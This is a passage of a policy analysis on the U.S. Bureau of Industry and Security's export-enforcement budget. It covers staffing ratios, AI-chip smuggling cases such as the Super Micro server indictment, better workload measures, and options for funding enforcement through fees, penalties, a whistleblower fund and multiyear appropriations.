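| | Fiscal 2013 | Fiscal 2023 | Change |
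|---|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
| Applications per Export Administration position | 114 | 174 | +52% |
| Applications per Export Enforcement position | 145 | 154 | +6% |
| End-use checks per Export Enforcement position | 6.0 | 6.1 | +1% |

Licensing staff took on almost all the extra work per person, so the rise in applications is a better argument for hiring more licensing officers than for hiring more agents.

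The number of applications has also fallen since its peak. BIS processed 40,649 in fiscal 2022, according to its budget request, and about 30,500 in calendar 2025, a drop of 25 percent. Both figures count finished applications, so slower processing and the shutdown in late 2025 may explain part of the drop. Congress funded 299 enforcement positions for fiscal 2026. At the 2025 volume, that would be about 102 applications per position, well below the 2013 level. These counts leave out smugglers, so the lower ratio doesn't mean BIS needs fewer agents.

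### Smuggled chips and the server case

Comparing enforcement spending with the value of smuggled chips seems more relevant than comparing it with the value of legal trade, because enforcement is supposed to reduce smuggling. But the value of smuggled chips is much less certain.

In the interview that TBPN summarized, Tim Fist, a researcher at the Institute for Progress, a technology policy think tank, estimated that about 100,000 controlled chips reached China through the black market in 2024. He put their value somewhere from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. The upper part of that range is more plausible. At $25,000 each, roughly the price of an advanced Nvidia chip at the time, the chips would be worth $2.5 billion, about 29 times the enforcement budget for fiscal 2024. The total would be under $1 billion only if the average price were less than $10,000.

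CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* cites reporting by The Information, a technology news site, that found at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. That implies a total of at least $800 million, though not necessarily in a single year. These figures cover only the smuggling that was found, so they are little help in estimating how much remained hidden.

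The best-documented case is the indictment over servers made by Super Micro, a California company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder and board member, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, worked with brokers whose customers were in China. They had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through its Taiwan facilities to the Southeast Asian company. A shipping firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

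Prosecutors say the buyer also had to get past inspections. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas before the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Some of the replicas later reappeared for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, the third defendant, and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the fakes.

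Authorities arrested Liaw and Sun in March 2026, and Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Fortune (2026) reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty and resigned his positions at the company the day after his arrest. BIS, which led the investigation jointly with the FBI, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. (In its annual report, the bureau describes all three defendants as Super Micro executives, but according to the Justice Department, Sun was an outside broker.)

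The Southeast Asian company in the case bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of these servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and that much more was diverted over the whole period, but they give no total. The purchases were about 20 times the enforcement budget for fiscal 2026, and the $510 million was about four times that budget.

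The budget looks tiny in these comparisons, but one investigation that probably cost a few million dollars at most led to charges over billions of dollars of equipment. If the allegations are true, though, servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars had reached China before anyone stopped the shipments.

The value of a case is also a poor guide to the work involved. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a separate indictment, which alleges that three men tried to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and send them to China through Thailand. Investigators in such a case may have to trace the same kinds of payments, messages and shipping records as in a case worth several hundred times as much.

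### Who makes these comparisons

Most comparisons of BIS's enforcement spending with the value of the chip trade come from people who want Congress to give BIS more money. The figures are usually close to correct, but several of the comparisons leave out something that would weaken them.

CSIS contrasts the bureau's budget of just under $200 million with "trillions of dollars in economic activity". The comparison is fair if that phrase refers to all US exports, because BIS could in principle investigate almost any of them. But exports under BIS licenses and exceptions made up only 1.3 percent of total US exports in fiscal 2023. The budget also covers the whole bureau, and enforcement received less than half of it.

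The Senate subcommittee's majority staff, working for Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that the budget for the bureau's core export control work had been essentially flat since 2010 after inflation, while exports had grown by 58 percent. The export figure is not adjusted for inflation. With the same adjustment for consumer prices, exports grew by about 13 percent.

Enforcement funding grew faster than that. It rose by 57 percent after inflation between fiscal 2011 and 2023, from about $31 per $1 million of all goods exports to $43. The staff may have been right about the rest of the bureau's core work, but not about enforcement, which employs the agents.

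The staff also wrote that BIS was handling over 40,000 licenses a year in 2023. The bureau's figures show that it received about 38,000 applications that year and approved about 32,000 or 33,000 of them. The 40,000 figure fits fiscal 2022 better.

The bureau's spending is often compared with the price of fighter jets. The subcommittee's staff noted that the bureau's $191 million budget was less than the cost of two jets. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors better technology for BIS, calculated that the increase requested for fiscal 2025 would cost a quarter as much as one F-35. The first comparison implies a price of more than $95 million per jet and the second about $128 million, a difference that may come from what each price includes. Both show that the country could easily afford a larger bureau, but not that the money would do more good there than if spent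 on jets. A jet is also a single purchase, while agents need salaries every year.

CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* makes a similar comparison between a proposed increase of $44.6 million a year and the tens of billions of dollars that the United States was spending to help Ukraine destroy Russian weapons, many of which contained American technology. This argument is better than the one about jets because it connects the spending with a cost that enforcement might reduce. It still depends on how many components the extra money would keep out of Russian hands, which the comparison can't show. Congress later gave BIS almost the same increase, $44 million for fiscal 2026, though mainly for enforcement staff rather than the technology CSIS had in mind.

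Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told appropriators that each dollar of enforcement helps protect "far larger investments" in American technology. That is very likely true, but it would be equally true if the budget were half as large or ten times larger. Most of the billions of dollars in smuggling the group cited is still only alleged, and the largest case specifies only $510 million.

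Administration officials tend to compare the bureau's cost with fines or with caseloads at other agencies, not with the value of trade. Kessler said the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger," by which he presumably meant only much larger. Taken literally, the phrase means at least 100 times larger, or about $12 billion a year, which is more than the value of all the goods that left the United States under a BIS license in fiscal 2023.

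### What a low ratio can show

A low ratio shows that the trade is large compared with the agency watching it. Arguing from this ratio for a larger budget assumes that the work of enforcement grows in line with the value of the trade, which is only partly true.

The ratio of enforcement spending to the value of the chip trade can fall simply because prices rise. Suppose a company buys 1,000 servers a year at $300,000 each, and the next generation costs $450,000 each. The value of the trade rises from $300 million to $450 million, so the ratio falls by a third if spending stays the same, but BIS still has 1,000 servers and one buyer to monitor. Some of the growth in Nvidia's sales since 2022 comes from its move to more expensive products.

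Large orders also take less work per dollar to check than small ones. A cloud company that doubles its order from $5 billion to $10 billion may not need twice as many checks, especially if it has a compliance department and a reputation to protect. A hundred new dealers who each buy $5 million of servers add only $500 million to the trade, but checking them could take an overseas officer most of a year.

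The Foundation for American Innovation makes a better case for linking the budget to the growth of the trade. The controls apply to chips above a performance level based on the best chips of about 2022 and 2023. As chips improve, more of the industry's output crosses that level, so BIS has more chips to track even if it never changes a rule. This argument is based on the number of chips rather than their price. The work probably does grow, but not necessarily at the same rate as the number of chips, for the reasons above.

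A more valuable trade can also need more enforcement even if it doesn't create more routine work. Higher prices in China make smuggling more profitable, and newer chips may be more useful to a foreign military. Both are reasons to spend more, but the ratio of spending to trade value doesn't measure either one. Better measures would be how much smugglers can earn per chip, or how much a given number of chips would add to China's computing power.

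The choice of a starting year causes another problem. Anyone who argues that enforcement should keep up with the trade has to say which year had the right ratio. To restore the ratio to Nvidia's sales at their 2025 level, Congress would have to provide very different amounts:

- about $910 million to match 2022
- about $340 million to match 2023
- about $140 million to match 2024

This range is so wide that almost any proposal would fall inside it, including the request for $301 million. Nobody has shown that the budget was the right size in any of the three years.

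In principle, Congress should add money until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. The right amount depends on how many diversions the new staff would stop, how much harm those diversions would have done, and whether smugglers would find another route. The ratio of spending to trade doesn't measure any of these, so a budget could be too small at $14,500 per $1 million of trade or large enough at $60.

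The ratio also does not reflect improvements in how BIS works. In its fiscal 2025 request, the bureau asked for $4 million for data and analysis tools, which it expected to cut the time for a typical search on a company or group of companies from 59 hours to about 2. The tools would also have run more than 450 automatic alerts, one of which could warn analysts when shipments of AI chips to a likely transit country rose sharply. The $4 million would have raised the ratio of the whole bureau's spending to trade by about 2 percent, but if the bureau's estimate of search times was realistic, analysts could have done almost 30 times as many searches in the same time.

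### Better measures

Counts of shipments, buyers and checks reflect the staff's work more closely. The most useful of these for the chip controls would probably be the share of buyers in high-risk countries that BIS visits each year, and how thoroughly it checks them.

Shipments are the easiest to count because exporters report them to the government. In fiscal 2023, exporters made about 214,000 shipments of the military goods, firearms and spacecraft whose regulation had moved from the State Department to BIS, or about 1,400 for each of 150 agents. The average shipment was worth about $48,000, less than a fifth of the price of a single advanced AI server. Counting shipments instead of dollars would therefore shift attention from chips to aircraft parts and guns. Shipments also vary widely in risk, so their total number is not a much better measure than the value of trade unless BIS separates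 sensitive goods and destinations from the rest.

For AI chips, the number of buyers is a better measure of the enforcement workload than the value of the trade. The Super Micro case involved $2.5 billion of servers but only one official buyer, and a thorough visit to that company's warehouse could in theory have exposed the whole scheme. BIS could count the companies outside the United States that hold more than a certain number of controlled chips and report how many of them its officers visited in the past year. It does not appear to publish such a count.

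The bureau publishes the number of end-use checks, which rose from 1,033 in fiscal 2013 to 1,840 in fiscal 2025. There were about 4 checks per 100 license applications in both fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2023, and about 6 per 100 in the most recent figures, which use applications for calendar 2025. Coverage of licensed trade has improved because checks have increased and applications have fallen, although not every check concerns a licensed shipment.

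Totals like these can hide large differences between countries. The Senate subcommittee found that four American chipmakers' combined exports to Armenia were nearly 12 times greater in 2023 than in 2021, after Russia began obtaining Western chips through its neighbors. Over fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS made five checks related to Russia in Armenia and none in Georgia, where exports had also jumped. It made 1,304 such checks worldwide in the same period. The five checks in Armenia are more informative to Congress than the ratio of the bureau's budget to all US exports.

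Southeast Asia may have a similar gap for AI chips. The Heritage Foundation noted in 2025 that a single Export Control Officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. If the region had 400 buyers, an officer making about 135 checks a year, the average for officers abroad, would need about three years to visit each buyer once. The same calculation with the actual number of buyers would let Congress judge how many of the 40 additional overseas posts in the fiscal 2027 request should go to the region.

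For countries without a nearby officer, BIS sends pairs of agents on short trips, which have no separate budget line. The subcommittee's staff reported that a pair can make 25 to 30 checks in a week, but that the bureau could visit these countries only every two or three years. Twenty more week-long trips a year would therefore add 500 to 600 checks and take 40 agent-weeks, less than one agent's working year, not counting preparation. That would be a cheap way to cover more buyers, although a quick visit may find less than an officer who knows the country would.

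A check is of little use if inspectors count boxes without testing what is inside. The replicas in the Super Micro case were meant to pass that kind of inspection. An inspector who turned on a random sample of servers and compared their electronic serial numbers with the manufacturer's records would be much harder to fool, but could visit fewer companies in a week. If Congress judged BIS only by checks per officer, it would encourage fast visits. Good checks also depend on staff skills, and a former BIS official told House investigators that the bureau had only one employee proficient in Mandarin during that official's time there.

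BIS finds a problem, or cannot confirm that everything is in order, in about a quarter of its checks. Officers mostly visit buyers who already look suspicious, so this rate does not apply to exports in general. To estimate how common diversion is, the bureau could use some of its checks on randomly chosen buyers. If the true diversion rate were 5 percent, 200 random checks a year on companies that hold AI chips would find about 10 cases, provided that inspectors recognized them. The sample would be too small to detect modest year-to-year changes, but after a few years it would give Congress some idea of whether the additional agents were reducing diversion.

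## Other ways to pay for enforcement

BIS depends on annual appropriations because Congress has banned fees for export licenses and has not given the bureau a general right to keep the fines it collects. Most alternatives would need a new law. A whistleblower program funded by fines has come furthest. The Senate passed it in May 2026, and it could also pay for ordinary enforcement.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, codified in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, bans any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application or other request under the export rules.

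The previous export statute, as printed in the U.S. Code (2015), sent penalties to the Treasury "as a miscellaneous receipt". The 2018 act's *Penalties* section in the U.S. Code does not specify where civil fines go, so they fall under a general federal rule. Officials who receive money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury unless a law lets them keep it. The act makes a narrow exception for undercover operations.

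| Money | Where it goes now |
|---|---|
| Civil fines | Generally the Treasury's general fund |
| Criminal fines | Mostly the Crime Victims Fund, which pays for services to victims |
| Forfeited property | Mostly funds run by the Justice and Treasury departments |
| Proceeds of undercover operations | The operation's own costs, then the Treasury |
| Payments for materials and services, such as seminars | BIS |

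Some penalties in cases about state sponsors of terrorism go to a separate fund for victims. Much of the money from criminal cases therefore already has another use, though the administration counts it when arguing that agents pay for themselves.

### License fees

Congress could lift the ban on application fees and let BIS keep what exporters pay. No bill to do this appears to be pending.

Fees already fund most of the State Department's office for arms exports. Companies that make or export military goods have to register and pay every year, and appropriations cover less than 17 percent of the office's costs, according to the Federal Register's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024). That year, the department proposed charging $3,000 to a company with no approved applications and $4,000 to one with up to five, with another $1,100 for each approval after the fifth.

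A fee of $1,100 per application would raise about $34 million a year from BIS's roughly 30,500 applications, more than a quarter of the $122 million Export Enforcement received for fiscal 2026. Covering the full $122 million would take a fee of about $4,000, which is trivial for a large chip company but a lot for a small firearms exporter.

Charging by the value of the goods would be easier on small companies, but the Constitution bans taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the services the exporter used. A fee that covers only the cost of reviewing an application would probably pass that test, but one that also pays for agents to investigate other companies would be harder to defend.

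The usual worry about funding an agency with fees is that it will favor approvals. The State Department's system has this weakness, since the department can collect $1,100 for an additional approval but nothing for a denial. It limits the problem by paying its licensing officers from appropriations, although fees pay for the contractors and computer systems that support them. BIS could go further and charge the same fee whether it approves or denies an application.

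Even then, the bureau would lose money whenever it dropped an unnecessary license requirement, or banned a sale so completely that nobody applied. The number of applications fell by about a quarter between fiscal 2022 and 2025, and the bureau's income would have fallen with it, though there is no reason to think smuggling fell too.

### Keeping part of the penalties

Congress could instead create an account to hold a share of BIS's civil fines and let the bureau spend the money on enforcement. The administration has not asked for this. In his February 2026 testimony, Peters said he wanted higher maximum fines but did not ask for BIS to keep the money.

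Income from penalties would be very uneven. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists annual civil and criminal penalties since fiscal 2011. They ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion, with a median of $29 million. If BIS had kept a fifth of that money, it would have received about $0.5 million in the worst year, $6 million in a typical year and more than $200 million in the best. An agent with support staff costs about $658,000, so this would pay for less than one agent in the worst year, nine in a typical year and more than 300 in the best. BIS would need a large reserve to fund a permanent workforce this way.

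Funding enforcement from penalties could also distort which cases BIS pursues, since large manufacturers can pay far more than smugglers' shell companies. If the account received only civil fines, BIS would also have a financial reason to settle a case that it might otherwise refer for prosecution. Research on American police departments suggests that they seize more property when they can keep more of it, and that local governments respond by cutting the departments' regular budgets. Congress might likewise cut BIS's regular budget.

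Letting BIS keep only a small share of its penalties would reduce these problems. The Justice Department keeps up to 3 percent of what it collects in civil debt cases. This helps cover the cost of collection but gives the department little reason to choose cases for the money. Three percent of the Applied Materials settlement would be about $7.6 million. The State Department's arms export office depends on fees for most of its budget but keeps none of its penalties, which averaged more than $7.6 million a year over a recent three-year period.

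Representative Keith Self has proposed raising the maximum fine from twice to four times the value of a transaction, or $1.2 million per violation, according to his office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). Higher fines may be a good way to deter large companies, but it would be safer if the bureau's budget did not depend on them.

### A whistleblower fund

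BIS can already pay informers. *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (U.S. Congress, 2026) lists "awards of compensation to informers" among the permitted uses of the bureau's money. But rewards come out of the same account as salaries, and the appropriation does not entitle an informer to a specific share of a fine.

On 10 July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee endorsed a more formal whistleblower program. Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* reports that Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, offered the amendment, which asked the Commerce Department for a plan covering eligibility, rewards, protection of informers and the money needed to run the program. The amendment did not create or fund the program.

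The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would do both. Rounds and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee had already approved a companion bill on 22 April 2026 (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The Senate bill was still waiting in the House in June (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026), and there is no sign that the House has acted since. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 if it has not become law by then.

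The text in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) sets out how the money would move:

1. BIS collects a fine in a case that depends on a whistleblower's information, and an equal amount goes into a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund.
2. If BIS grants a reward, the whistleblower receives 10 to 30 percent of the amount collected.
3. The fund pays for running the program, including investigating tips.
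4. If BIS has paid all outstanding awards, it can use the fund for any enforcement of the export rules.
5. At the end of the fiscal year, whatever remains goes to the Treasury, except for money set aside for expected awards.

BIS would not need a new appropriation for any of this. If a tip had led to the $252 million Applied Materials settlement, the reward would have been between $25 million and $76 million. That would have left at least $176 million, more than Export Enforcement's whole budget for the year. The annual transfer to the Treasury would limit how much of this BIS could use, since it could not save the money for next year's salaries. The transfer might also encourage hurried spending each September.

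IAPS and analysts at the Center for a New American Security and American Compass support the program. However, IAPS warns in its brief that letting BIS spend the fund on general enforcement could encourage unjust penalties, and it recommends limiting the fund to rewards and the program's own costs. The Senate did not adopt that limit, but it should have. The bill is modeled on the whistleblower program at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose fund pays rewards but not the SEC's general enforcement costs. IAPS credits that program with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade.

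The case for paying for tips is much stronger than the case for using them to fund the bureau. Most violations happen abroad, where BIS has few people, and the bill would let foreigners claim rewards. In March 2025 Singapore arrested three people over $390 million worth of AI servers after an anonymous tip. BIS has also missed very large violations. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made millions of chips for the Chinese company Huawei through front companies, and Lawfare notes that the violation was discovered only after an outside research firm examined a Huawei chip.

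Paying informers a percentage of the fine works less well against small smugglers, because the informer gets nothing if BIS cannot collect, however dangerous the shipment was. The Treasury Department already rewards tips about sanctions violations and money laundering, including some linked to illegal exports, but a tip that leads only to a civil penalty from BIS does not qualify.

The program would also cost BIS money before it brought any in. BIS would have 120 days to set up the program and a secure website, and 60 days to judge whether each tip was credible. It would have to pay for this from its existing budget until the first fines arrived. IAPS expects the fund to take perhaps one or two years to build up, assuming a steady flow of penalties. But under the Senate text, only fines in whistleblower cases count toward the fund, and large cases take years, so the wait could be longer unless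 earlier tips had already started some of those cases.

### Payments on chip sales to China

In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses (Lowenkron and Sasso, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, 2025). NPR reported that it was unclear what authority the administration had for the deal (*Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*, 2025). A payment for a license looks very much like the kind of fee the 2018 act bans.

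The administration chose a different method for Nvidia's more powerful H200. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review and incur a 25 percent import tax before they go on to China, according to TechInformed. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a January 2026 proclamation that put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips imported for customers outside the United States. Calling the charge an import tariff avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least in form.

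None of this money goes to BIS automatically. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to use the 15 percent payments to reduce the national debt, according to Zafar's *Trump Administration Will Use NVIDIA’s 15% China H20 GPU Sales Tax*. Congress could dedicate part of the tariff to the bureau. The tariff on $860 million of chips would equal the $215 million increase in the fiscal 2027 request. But Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by April 2026, according to Lutnick, so a budget that depended on those sales would have received nothing from them.

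The main argument for giving BIS a share of the revenue from approved chip sales is that these sales create work for the bureau, which has to check who uses the chips. But a share would also give the bureau a financial interest in approving sales of advanced chips to the country it is trying hardest to keep them from. Of the alternatives, this one creates the worst incentive. Congress could weaken that incentive by appropriating a fixed sum instead of a percentage, but that would be close to an ordinary budget increase.

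Some Democrats want to end the payments. Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced the *BIS License Fee Prohibition Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would ban revenue sharing and any other payment that a company has to make to get or keep an export license. The government would have 30 days to return what it had already collected. In a statement published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Kamlager-Dove warned of licenses "sold to the highest bidder". It is debatable whether the bill would also cover the tariff, because the tariff formally applies to imports, not to the license.

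### Supplemental and longer-lasting appropriations

Congress can give BIS more money outside the annual bill without creating a new source of income. After Russia invaded Ukraine, a supplemental law paid for temporary staff at the bureau. Such laws can pass quickly in a crisis, but the bureau can't count on getting another. If Congress labels funding as an emergency, the President can also block it by rejecting that label, as he did with $20 million for the bureau in 2025.

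One-time money suits computer systems and equipment better than salaries, unless Congress lets an agency spend it over several years. In July 2025 Congress gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement about $75 billion to use over roughly four years, which let it do much of its hiring without relying on annual appropriations. A far smaller multiyear sum would let BIS recruit agents the same way.

The simplest change is to make more of the regular appropriation available until spent. For fiscal 2026, $94 million of the bureau's $235 million had no time limit. *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft for fiscal 2027, includes the same $94 million, although the total is much larger. The committee may have copied the number. Keeping the 2026 proportion would raise the amount to about $166 million.

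This would give BIS more time to hire without changing its incentives or increasing its total funding. But appropriators might see a large unspent balance and cut the next year's budget or cancel the balance.

### Who would control the money

Congress would have less control over BIS if the bureau could pay its agents from fees, fines or other income without an appropriation. Appropriators use the annual bill to demand reports, restrict transfers and change priorities.

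The Patent and Trademark Office, another Commerce Department agency, uses fee funding differently. For fiscal 2026 Congress set its budget at $4.956 billion and reduced the taxpayer contribution as fees came in, to an expected final total of zero. Any extra fees go into a reserve, and the office must send both appropriations committees a plan before spending them. The International Trade Administration does this on a smaller scale, with fees covering $20 million of its $582 million budget.

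BIS could use the same arrangement for license fees, and in principle for fines. Congress would still decide how many agents to fund, and if taxpayers made up the difference, BIS would not have to dismiss agents in a year when fines were low. But the bureau would still have to wait for Congress to pass its budget. The patent office stayed open during the 2025 shutdown because it had fees in reserve from earlier years. To get the same protection, BIS would need a reserve and permission to spend it when Congress had not passed a budget.
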